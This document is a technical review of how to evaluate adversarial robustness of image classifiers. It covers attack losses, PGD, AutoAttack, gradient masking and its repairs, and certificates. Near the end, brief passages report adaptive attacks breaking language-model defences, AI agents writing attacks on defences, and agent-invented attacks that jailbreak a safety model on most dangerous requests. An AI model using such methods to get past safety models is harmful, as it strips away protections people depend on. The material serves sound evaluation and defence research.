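In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, Yu and Xu calculated how far apart the two highest logits must be for the gradient to round to zero. The gap is about 16.64 in half precision (16 bits per number), 103.28 in single precision (32 bits) and 744.44 in double precision (64 bits). The cat picture with logits 4, 2 and −1 has a gap of 2. If a developer multiplied all the network's logits by 100, the gap would become 200. The network would classify every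 image as before, but PGD in single precision would get a zero gradient, and an evaluator might conclude that the network was perfectly robust.

Something similar happened with defensive distillation, a defence that divides the logits by a constant such as 100 during training and removes the division afterwards. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. Distillation had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image.

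Yu and Xu studied a more recent case, a CIFAR-10 defence called neural level sets, whose logit gaps run into the thousands. Its accuracy was 81.30% on ordinary images and 79.12% after 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy. The same attack with a margin-based loss reduced accuracy to 40.07%. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss also restores the gradient without changing any prediction, as Croce and Hein (2020) showed on this defence in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

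### Losses that compare logits

Carlini and Wagner avoid both problems by using the logits directly. To make the model choose a wrong class t, their attack lowers

f(x′) = max( (highest logit other than z_t) − z_t, −κ ).

This loss is positive while another class has a higher logit than t and zero when the two are equal. It stops falling once t's logit is higher by κ, a constant that sets how confident the model must be in the wrong class. For an untargeted attack, PGD can maximise the highest wrong logit minus the true one, which is the margin with its sign reversed. The result is −0.40 for Version A and 0.50 for Version B, so the successful version now scores higher.

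The size of the margin still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein remove this dependence with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss,

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The cat picture gives −(4 − 2)/(4 + 1) = −0.4, and multiplying the logits by 100 leaves this unchanged. The altered picture, with logits 2.5, 3 and −1, gives 0.125. As with the margin, a positive value means a wrong label. The denominator favours points where the runner-up is close to the true class and the third class is well behind.

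The targeted version replaces the numerator with z_y − z_t and the denominator with z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2. With the original denominator, the loss would be stuck at −1 whenever the target was the third-highest class, because the numerator and denominator would be equal.

Yu and Xu propose keeping the cross-entropy loss but rescaling each image's logits at every step so that the top two differ by about 1. They compared the four losses on many networks, using 100 PGD steps with momentum and a shrinking step size. The table shows robust accuracy for four CIFAR-10 defences. The last column gives each defence's lowest figure on a public leaderboard, from a combination of attacks with at least 4,900 iterations.

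| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Rescaled cross-entropy | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% | 39.77% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.21% |

On the last network, the margin and DLR losses did slightly worse than cross-entropy, so ignoring most of the classes can also weaken an attack. Rescaled cross-entropy was the strongest loss on all four networks. Yu and Xu attribute its advantage on networks with small gaps to rounding errors, which grow as an image approaches the decision boundary. Their tests make this doubtful, since PGD gave nearly the same robust accuracy in half, single and double precision.

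A likelier explanation is that rescaling changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient. In Version A, the gap is 0.40, so rescaling multiplies the logits by about 2.5. This raises the strongest wrong class's share of the wrong classes' total weight in the gradient from 29% to 63%, leaving 37% for the others.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

Unlike PGD, Carlini and Wagner's full attack has no fixed budget. Like Szegedy and colleagues' method, it looks for the smallest change that produces the chosen label. Its ℓ2 version minimises

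‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

where c sets how much the wrong label matters relative to the size of the change. The attack runs many times to find the smallest c that changes the label, because a larger one makes it change the image more than it has to. To keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, it writes each as ½(tanh w + 1) and optimises w, which can be any number.

Carlini and Wagner tested seven versions of f. On MNIST with random target classes, successful perturbations had an average length of 3.47 with the logit-based version and 4.35 with cross-entropy. They explain the difference by noting that a single value of c has to suit the whole search. They report that the gradient of the cross-entropy version averaged 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial one, about half a million times larger. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the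 end. Logits change almost linearly along the same path, so one value can work throughout.

These tests used 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, for a total of 200,000 gradient steps per image, or about 400,000 forward passes. Most of these steps were unnecessary, since 1,000 steps usually came within 5% of the best result.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced a method that searches for small perturbations with much less computation. For a linear classifier with two classes, the shortest path to a different label is perpendicular to the decision boundary. In the earlier logistic example, the score is 0.6 and the weights are (2, −1), so the boundary is 0.6/√5 ≈ 0.268 away. Moving the input from (0.5, 0.4) to (0.26, 0.52) brings the score to exactly zero. The ℓ2 step of length 0.25 failed on this input because it was slightly too short.

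For a network with several classes, DeepFool treats the logits as linear near the current image. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives the steps. For each wrong class i, the attack computes wᵢ = ∇zᵢ − ∇z_y and estimates the distance to that class's boundary as

|zᵢ − z_y| / ‖wᵢ‖₂.

DeepFool picks the class with the smallest estimated distance, |zᵢ − z_y| / ‖wᵢ‖₂, where wᵢ is the input gradient of zᵢ − z_y. It then moves the input by |zᵢ − z_y| · wᵢ / ‖wᵢ‖₂² and repeats until the label changes. The nearest class may not be the one with the second-highest logit. A class whose logit is 2 below the true one is 0.5 away if ‖wᵢ‖₂ is 4, while a class 3 below is only 0.3 away if ‖wᵢ‖₂ is 10. Comparing these distances requires a separate gradient for each class, so one step with ten classes takes about as much computation as 11 forward passes.

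*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* points out that DeepFool doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation on a neural network. DeepFool stops at the first error it finds, even if a closer one exists in another direction. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison on CIFAR-10, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.85 in length, while their own attack's averaged 0.17 when it could choose the easiest target class. They estimate that their attack is typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones.

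An evaluator can use the size of the smallest perturbation found for each input to calculate robust accuracy at any budget. A fixed-budget attack can also find small perturbations if the evaluator runs it repeatedly, raising the budget after a failure and lowering it after a success. Smallest-perturbation attacks are poorly suited to randomised models because the perturbed inputs lie so close to the decision boundary that slight randomness can restore the correct label.

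### Adjusting the step size automatically

Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) removes the need to choose a step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, and decides at set checkpoints whether to halve them. In a 100-step run, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The first interval is long so that the attack can explore the region before it settles down. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step if either of these is true:

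- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't risen since then.

After halving, the attack continues from the best point it has found. The earlier PGD example that alternated between two points would fail the first test, because only every second step raised its loss. APGD also adds momentum. If u is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach from xᵗ, the next point is

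xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + 0.75 (u − xᵗ) + 0.25 (xᵗ − xᵗ⁻¹) ).

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks, giving every attack the same number of steps and restarts. The table shows the average robust accuracy for APGD and for the PGD version that was most often the strongest.

| Loss | Best PGD version | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
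| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with a logit-based loss lowered average robust accuracy by 4 to 5 points, while replacing PGD with APGD lowered it by 1 to 2. If an evaluator has time to change only one, the loss is the better choice. APGD did worse than PGD mainly on networks where steps as long as 2ε worked best, which Croce and Hein take as a sign that the defence had made the gradients misleading.

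### AutoAttack's four parts

No single loss or search rule finds every adversarial example. Liu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-34 with 500 steps of PGD and 500 steps of Carlini and Wagner's (C&W) attack. PGD fooled the model on 1.84% of images that C&W missed, and C&W fooled it on 1.57% of images that PGD missed. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack, which counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

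| Part | What it does | Runs per image | Most computation per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | Seeks any wrong label within the budget | 1 | 100 gradient steps |
| APGD, targeted DLR | Seeks one of the nine most likely wrong labels | 9 | 900 gradient steps |
| FAB, targeted | Seeks the smallest perturbation for the same nine labels | 9 | 900 gradient steps |
| Square Attack | Searches at random without gradients | 1 | 5,000 queries |

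Like DeepFool, FAB (fast adaptive boundary) treats the boundary between two classes as linear near the current image. In the worst case, AutoAttack takes 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries per image, equivalent to about 8,800 forward passes, more than half of which are queries. With early stopping, only images that withstand every attack need all of these passes. If half of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images do, those images require about 44 million forward passes, about as much computation as 290 epochs of ordinary training.

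Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences that use no randomness. They measured lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for all but one, where it was 0.03 percentage points higher. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight.

Each of AutoAttack's four attacks failed badly on at least one model except targeted DLR, which was less than 12 points behind the best of the four on every model. APGD with cross-entropy left one network with 89.48% accuracy, while targeted DLR reduced it to zero. Square Attack was the strongest of the four on all nine MNIST networks and on one CIFAR-10 network whose output jumps as the input changes. AutoAttack left that CIFAR-10 network with 18.50% accuracy, but a longer run of Square Attack, with 10 restarts of 10,000 queries, left only 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. Croce and Hein therefore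 describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

### Comparing attacks at equal cost

Researchers who propose an attack usually also choose the settings for the attacks they compare it with. *AttackBench*, by Cinà and colleagues, instead ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. The paper reports 815 experiments on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, but the runs it lists add up to 650 (510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet).

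Their score compares each attack with an imaginary best attack, which uses the smallest perturbation that any implementation found for each image. They plot robust accuracy against the budget, from zero up to ε₀, where the best attack fools the model on every image. If A is the area under an attack's curve, A* the area under the best attack's curve, and ρ the accuracy without an attack, then

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

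For example, if ρ = 0.9 and ε₀ = 0.1, then ρε₀ is 0.09. If A* is 0.03 and A is 0.036, the attack scores (0.09 − 0.036)/(0.09 − 0.03), or 90%. An attack that always matches the best scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores zero. The overall score for a dataset is the average over its networks.

| Norm | What it measures | Leader on CIFAR-10 | Score | Leader on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
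| ℓ0 | Number of changes | σ-zero | 98.4% | σ-zero |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the absolute changes | PDPGD | 93.2% | APGD |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | DDN, level with APGD | 92.9% | DDN |
| ℓ∞ | Largest single change | Targeted APGD | 97.6% | Targeted APGD |

σ-zero, PDPGD and DDN are all gradient attacks that look for the smallest perturbation. APGD works within a fixed budget but still scored well when Cinà and colleagues searched over budgets. None of the leading attacks used a fixed step size, and nearly all the highest-ranked ones normalised or projected the gradient, so that its size didn't determine the length of the step.

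Implementations of the same attack sometimes had very different scores. The original ℓ1 version of APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in the ART library scored 26%. ART defaulted to five random starts instead of one, which used up the 2,000 passes before the search could reach small budgets. Its low score therefore doesn't mean that it would be weak at a single budget with no limit on passes.

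On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 39.1% under the ℓ∞ norm, while another library's version scored 97%. The original code used cross-entropy and the library used DLR by default, which may explain much of the gap. Readers therefore need to know which implementation and loss an evaluator used, not only that a model "withstood APGD".

### Searching in stages

Liu and colleagues designed their attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), to avoid high-loss points such as Version A. It divides its steps into stages, each starting where the previous one ended. The first stage lowers the true class's share, p_y. Each later stage tries to bring the strongest wrong class, with share p_w, past the true class, while also reducing the second-largest share, then the third-largest, and so on. For an image that the model still classifies correctly, the loss in stage n works out to

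(p_w − p_y) / (p_w − p₍ₙ₎),

where p₍ₙ₎ is the nth-largest share. (In stage 2, the second-largest share is p_w itself, so a tiny constant prevents division by zero, and the attack simply narrows the gap between p_w and p_y.)

In Version A, p_y is 0.3025, p_w is 0.2024 and the third-largest share is 0.0983, so the stage 3 loss is −0.96. Suppose a step moves 0.03 from the third class to the strongest wrong class. A class with a share of 0.0935 becomes the third-largest, and the stage 3 loss rises to about −0.50. The cross-entropy stays at 1.196 because the true class's share hasn't changed.

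Liu and colleagues compared SDM with PGD and APGD on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255, giving each attack 500 steps in total. SDM repeated a cycle of five 25-step stages four times, while APGD used 10 restarts of 50 steps. On a ResNet-34 with standard adversarial training, the success rates were 56.55% for PGD, 57.28% for APGD and 58.79% for SDM. SDM's average lead across four kinds of adversarial training was larger, at 5.04 points over PGD and 4.23 over APGD.

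The choice of loss probably accounts for much of the larger lead. On the network trained with MART, one of these methods, PGD succeeded on 48.47% of images and SDM on 54.43%, but Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 53.70%. APGD is slightly ahead of SDM on CIFAR-10 from 16/255 upwards in the SDM paper's own results, although the paper describes SDM as the strongest attack at every budget.

SDM's advantage is clearest in short runs. On the ResNet-34 with standard adversarial training, its success rate was 56.87% after 10 steps, slightly higher than PGD's after 500. It rose to 58.34% after 20 steps and 58.65% after 50. Going from 50 to 500 steps added 0.14 points. Liu and colleagues chose how to divide the steps into stages partly by testing on this network, so short runs may be slightly less successful on other networks.

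SDM's average success rate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) was 0.25 points lower than AutoAttack's, but SDM used only 15% to 20% as much computation. On a large ImageNet network, 100 steps of SDM succeeded 70.31% of the time, and AutoAttack succeeded 70.52% of the time. Liu and colleagues report that SDM took 3.12 hours on one graphics card, while AutoAttack took 111.92 hours.

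SDM can't replace AutoAttack as a final test, however, because it has no gradient-free component. It also computes its losses from softmax probabilities, so it should get stuck on networks with very large logits unless the evaluator rescales them. Replacing APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised the average success rate by 0.41 points.

### From a first check to a final test

An evaluator can first run the tests that need the least compute, then pass only the images that withstand each test to the next. The figures below are upper limits on the number of forward passes per image.

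1. **Check the gradients (2 passes).** Record the gap between the two highest logits and count the images whose gradient is exactly zero. If there are many, rescale the logits or use a logit-based loss.
2. **Run a short attack (about 40 passes).** Take 20 steps of SDM, or of PGD on the margin. If the model fails on most images, it isn't robust at this budget, and the evaluator can stop.
3. **Run APGD with cross-entropy (200 passes).** If it succeeds much less often than a logit-based attack with the same number of steps, the loss is a poor guide on this model.
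4. **Run APGD with targeted DLR (1,800 passes).** Try the nine most likely wrong classes.
5. **Add FAB and Square Attack (about 6,800 passes).** These complete AutoAttack.
6. **Search further before publishing a robustness claim.** Use more steps, restarts and queries, along with attacks designed for the particular defence.

The fifth test takes the most computation of the first five and often adds little. On the 13 most robust CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, the full AutoAttack lowered accuracy by at most 0.24 points more than targeted DLR alone. But the difference was 4.26 points on one of the weaker networks and nearly 14 points on the one with a discontinuous output. Since an evaluator doesn't know which kind of network a new defence will resemble, a published figure should include the fifth test.

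## Checking that the gradients can be trusted

A gradient attack finds adversarial examples only if the input gradient points roughly towards them. Some defences spoil the gradient without removing the adversarial examples, which researchers call gradient masking. A masked model can withstand thousands of PGD steps and still fail on a perturbation that an attacker finds another way. An evaluator therefore has to check the gradients before concluding anything from a failed attack.

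### How a defence spoils the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. None had a mathematical proof of its claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their claimed robustness held up.

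The seven defences spoiled the gradient in three ways. One is a shattered gradient, which is missing or wrong, usually because part of the defence isn't differentiable. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.05 before classification, the derivative is zero almost everywhere, as it is with decision trees, but a change large enough to alter the rounded value still reaches the network.

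A stochastic gradient comes from a defence that adds randomness, such as resizing the image by a random amount or switching off random neurons. Each gradient is correct for one random draw, but the model uses a new draw each time it processes the image.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that process the image in a long loop, such as by repeatedly adjusting it to look more like the training data. The backward pass multiplies the derivative by another factor for each round of the loop. If every factor is 0.5, 100 rounds shrink the derivative by a factor of about 10³⁰, and if every factor is 1.5, they enlarge it by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷.

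| Defence | What spoils the gradient | Accuracy under attack, as reported | Accuracy after re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Thresholds | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations, strongest version | Non-differentiable, random steps | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | A long loop that cleans the image | 46% | 9% |

The partly broken defence, Defense-GAN, uses an image generator to rebuild each handwritten digit before classifying it. The attack succeeded on 45% of images. Athalye and colleagues showed that a generator that rebuilt images perfectly would have given no protection, so the remaining accuracy came from the real generator's imperfections.

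Masking can also arise by accident. The literature review *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and loss weighting.

### Replacing a part on the backward pass

Athalye and colleagues' repair for shattered gradients is the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The forward pass runs the real defence. On the backward pass, the attacker replaces the non-differentiable part with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Many defences clean the image with some function g before passing it to a network f, and their designers try to keep g(x) close to x. The attacker can then treat g as if it did nothing:

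∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

Suppose a developer defends the earlier logistic regression example, with weights (2, −1) and input (0.5, 0.4), by rounding inputs to the nearest 0.05. The true gradient of the loss is now zero. BPDA takes the gradient at the rounded input, which is still (0.5, 0.4), and gets (−0.709, 0.354), the same as without the defence. FGSM therefore takes the same step as before, to (0.25, 0.65). Rounding doesn't change these values, so the attack still succeeds.

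BPDA adds no passes through the network, but each gradient is slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more steps. The forward pass has to stay exact. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function in both passes, the attack was many times less effective on thermometer encoding and failed completely on PixelDefend.

BPDA also works on some loops, because the attacker can skip the loop on the backward pass, as in the attack on PixelDefend. Alternatively, the attacker can write the image as x = h(z), choosing h so that the cleaning loop leaves every h(z) unchanged. The attacker can then search over z without including the loop in the calculation.

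### Averaging over random draws

Against a randomised defence, the attacker wants a perturbation that works on most draws. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore averages the gradient over n random draws t₁ to tₙ at every step:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)).

Each draw needs its own forward and backward pass, so an attack with T steps and n draws per step takes about as much compute per image as 2nT forward passes. The error in the average shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many draws. Suppose the true derivative for one pixel value is 0.2, and single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of the average, so the table shows how often that sign is right.

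| Draws per step | Right sign | Forward passes for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 200 |
| 10 | 74% | 2,000 |
| 100 | 98% | 20,000 |

An attack can succeed even if some gradient signs are wrong, because it changes thousands of values at once and errors partly cancel over successive steps. Athalye and colleagues used ten draws per step against a defence that randomly switches off neurons, which was enough to reduce its accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031. Its developers had tested it with a single gradient step. With ten draws per step, the gradient steps in a full AutoAttack run would take up to 38,000 forward passes per image instead of 3,800.

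The paper that introduced random resizing and padding called an attack over many more random patterns "computationally impossible". The defence can resize and place an image in 12,528 ways, but the paper tested it with perturbations fitted to a small fixed set of these, which failed on the rest. Expectation over transformation (EOT) draws new patterns at every step and doesn't need to go through them all. When Athalye and colleagues used EOT against the defence, accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

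Randomness made the attack require more computation, but Athalye and colleagues argue that increasing the time to compute each adversarial example from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust.

### Five checks and what each reveals

An evaluator can check for gradient masking by comparing pairs of attacks in which one is known in advance to be stronger. Athalye and colleagues recommend the first four of these checks.

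1. Raise the budget. Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so robust accuracy should fall, usually by a lot. If it barely moves, the attack is stuck.
2. Remove the limit. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, which always gets the same label. On a test set with ten equally common classes, accuracy can then be no higher than 10%. At a budget of 1, the attacker can substitute any image, and accuracy should be zero. Whatever remains is a failure of the search.
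3. Compare many steps with one. PGD should beat FGSM. If it doesn't, it is probably caught at a local peak or using a bad step size. (If FGSM fails and PGD succeeds on nearly every image, the likely cause is catastrophic overfitting, a fault of training on one-step attacks.)
4. Compare the white-box attack with transfer and query attacks. If an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients finds more errors, the gradients are misleading.
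5. Double the number of steps. If accuracy drops by several more points, the search hadn't finished.

Athalye and colleagues also suggest testing 100,000 or more random points within the perturbation budget. This random search should not find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. It takes more than eleven times as many forward passes per image as a full AutoAttack run, so most evaluators could run it on only a few images.

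The fourth check needs some judgement. On small images, a query attack can beat a gradient attack by a fraction of a percentage point because it searched for much longer. A clear lead after a few thousand queries is a stronger sign that the gradients are unreliable.

Passing the fifth check alone is weak evidence, because an attack that is stuck also stops improving. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* tracked the loss over 20 PGD steps on 3,000 images for each of three small clothing-image classifiers. The average loss levelled off before the last step on all three. Two of them were adversarially trained, one at ε = 0.1 and one at 0.2, and they ended with similar losses, 0.39 and 0.44. But their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8% and 68%.

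The paper concludes that loss curves don't reveal how robust a model is. Its comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it recorded the curves at ε = 0.1. The robust accuracies there were 73% and 75%, so one would expect similar curves. The first network did behave as it should on the first check, with its accuracy falling from 73% to 8% when the budget doubled.

The directions of the gradients differed more. At the start of the attack, the cosine similarity between successive gradients averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1, but only 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. Gradients that change direction this much could be a sign of masking, or the loss could be flat and irregular near the images. The study measured robustness only with PGD, so its results don't show which explanation is right. A query attack on the second network would have helped distinguish them.

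### Thermometer encoding before and after

Thermometer encoding shows how the checks and repairs work together. Its developers wanted to make networks less linear because Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had attributed adversarial examples to linearity. The defence replaces each pixel value with a row of 0s and 1s, using a 1 for every threshold the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero, but raising it to 0.71 adds a seventh 1.

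The developers knew that ordinary PGD wouldn't work, so they designed an attack for the encoded values. Under this attack, the network kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. With adversarial training as well, it kept 80%, compared with roughly 50% for adversarial training alone.

The fourth check should have raised doubts about the 80% accuracy under the white-box attack. A transfer attack, which used adversarial examples computed on a separate, adversarially trained network, reduced the defended network's accuracy further, to 67%.

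Athalye and colleagues then applied BPDA. On the backward pass, they replaced the k-th entry of an l-level code with the ramp

min( max(x − k/l, 0), 1 ),

which has a slope of 1 once the value has passed the threshold. (Their paper says that rounding the ramp down gives back the code, but it has to be rounded up.) Accuracy fell from 50% to 0% without adversarial training and from 80% to 30% with it. The combined defence was therefore weaker than adversarial training alone. It had trained against the developers' own attack, which was too weak to prepare it for a stronger one.

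Later defences have failed in similar ways. Diffusion purification adds noise to an image, then uses an image generator to remove the noise step by step, aiming to remove the perturbation too. Its randomness and its long loop can each make gradients unreliable. Talluri cites a 2025 study by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, which found that earlier evaluations had used incorrect gradients and too few random draws. When the study corrected both, the defence's robustness collapsed, even with a majority vote over several purified copies.

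*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) retested 12 recent defences for language models. The attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero, but the paper's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

### Attacks designed for one defence

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all 13 defences they studied, and reduced the accuracy of most to that of an undefended or baseline model.

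Many developers had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it without adapting it to their own defence. Others had chosen a loss whose highest value didn't guarantee a wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences.

One of the 13 defences, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. It keeps the k largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. If k is 1 and a layer's activations are 1.00, 0.98 and 0.30, only the first is kept. Raising the second by 0.03 makes it the winner, and the layer's output changes completely. The gradient doesn't reflect this jump because it describes only how the current winners respond. For losses that are hard to differentiate, Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying query attacks, even when the evaluator has the parameters.

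Attacking a detector, which rejects images that look adversarial, requires a different objective. The attacker can pick an ordinary image of another class and perturb the original until the two images produce nearly the same activations in an inner layer. Those activations then give little indication that the altered image is unusual.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that weak tests can't show the value of the ideas behind these defences, not that the ideas are worthless. They also argue that no fixed procedure will be enough and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Since 2020, other researchers have tried to automate both the checks and the attacks.

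### Automatic warnings

Talluri's software, Auto-ART, screens a model for gradient masking before running compute-intensive attacks. It mainly checks the average length of the input gradient and raises a warning when this exceeds 0.1. The check computes one gradient per image, which takes 0.8 to 3.1 seconds per model on one graphics card. Auto-ART also compares white-box with black-box attacks.

The full set of signals detected 11 of the 12 configurations known to mask gradients (92%). Gradient length alone detected 75%. However, Talluri chose the threshold for gradient length using the same 12 configurations, so the detection rate on new defences could well be lower.

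The signal also detects only one kind of problem. Long gradients may indicate an unstable model, but the very confident networks described earlier have gradients that round to zero, so they would pass. The software flagged two of ten networks from a public leaderboard. One, trained with fast adversarial training, keeps 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack. Yu and Xu's plain PGD attack had already reduced its accuracy to 45.75%, so its gradients seem quite informative and the warning was probably a false alarm. An evaluator can use such a screen to decide what to examine first, but it doesn't replace the five checks.

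### AI agents that break defences

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can write the attacks themselves. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the usual perturbation limit. It breaks the defence if accuracy falls below half its level without an attack. The benchmark contains 51 defences in their original research code and 24 from a self-study course, which were rewritten to be easy to analyse.

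| Agent | Course exercises broken | Real-world defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

These scores date from July 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figures probably understate what agents can do now.

An earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), shows where agents failed. The best one at the time, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 real-world defences to run on an image in the required form. It made 22 of them differentiable, carried out a working FGSM attack on 13, and broke 11 with PGD. When it failed to make a defence differentiable, the cause was almost always a component with no obvious smooth replacement. In one case, it wrote a custom gradient that just added up the pixel values, which gave the attack a useless direction.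 It never found a correct fix for masked gradients.

No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. So part of the gap between the exercises and the real code comes from programming problems and is weak evidence about robustness.

The attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so a developer could run an agent on a new defence before publishing it. If the agent succeeds, others don't have to break the defence themselves, but a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness while agents still miss defences that people can break.

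More recently, *Claudini* used agents to invent new white-box attack algorithms for language models. The best of these attacks succeeded on up to 80% of dangerous requests to one safety model, compared with less than 50% for existing methods.

### What a certificate adds and what it costs

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound because they prove that an image is robust. If AutoAttack leaves a model with 55% accuracy and a verifier certifies 30% of the test images, the true robust accuracy lies between 30% and 55%, because 25% of the images survived the attack but were not certified.

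One way to get a certificate is to bound the network's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) consider a network that turns images into features and a classifier that labels the features. They prove that if the label stays the same for any shift of the features up to ε, it stays the same for any change to the image up to ε/L. If ε is 1 and L is 5, the image can change by up to 0.2 without changing the label.

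Computing L exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so practical methods use an upper bound. The product of the individual layers' bounds is quick to compute but can be far too high. If each of 20 layers can magnify a difference by 1.5, the product is about 3,300, and a tolerance of 1 in the features guarantees a tolerance of only 0.0003 in the image, though the true safe distance may be much larger. Tighter methods take more computation, and Auto-ART applies the one it uses only to networks with fewer than a million parameters.

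Khan and colleagues keep L low during training by penalising violations at random points near the training images. On MNIST, their best model kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.20. They call this empirical robustness, because random points can miss a violation just as random noise can miss an adversarial example.

Randomised smoothing works on networks of any size. It classifies many copies of the image with added Gaussian noise and returns the most common label. The more often the copies agree, the larger the ℓ2 distance within which that label can't change. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the true share of copies with the winning label is at least p, the certified distance is

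σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The evaluator has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. Even if all of them agree, 100 copies show only that p is at least 0.933, at 99.9% confidence. The table gives the largest distance that can be certified with σ = 0.25.

| Noisy copies (forward passes) | Lower bound on p | Largest certified ℓ2 distance |
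|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

Auto-ART uses 100 or 1,000 copies. At this noise level, 100 would never be enough to certify the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, but 1,000 can be enough and would still take far fewer passes than AutoAttack. However, an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 covers an ℓ∞ budget of only about 2.3/255, so certifying it is little evidence of robustness at 8/255. The proof also covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and each prediction made in use also takes many passes.

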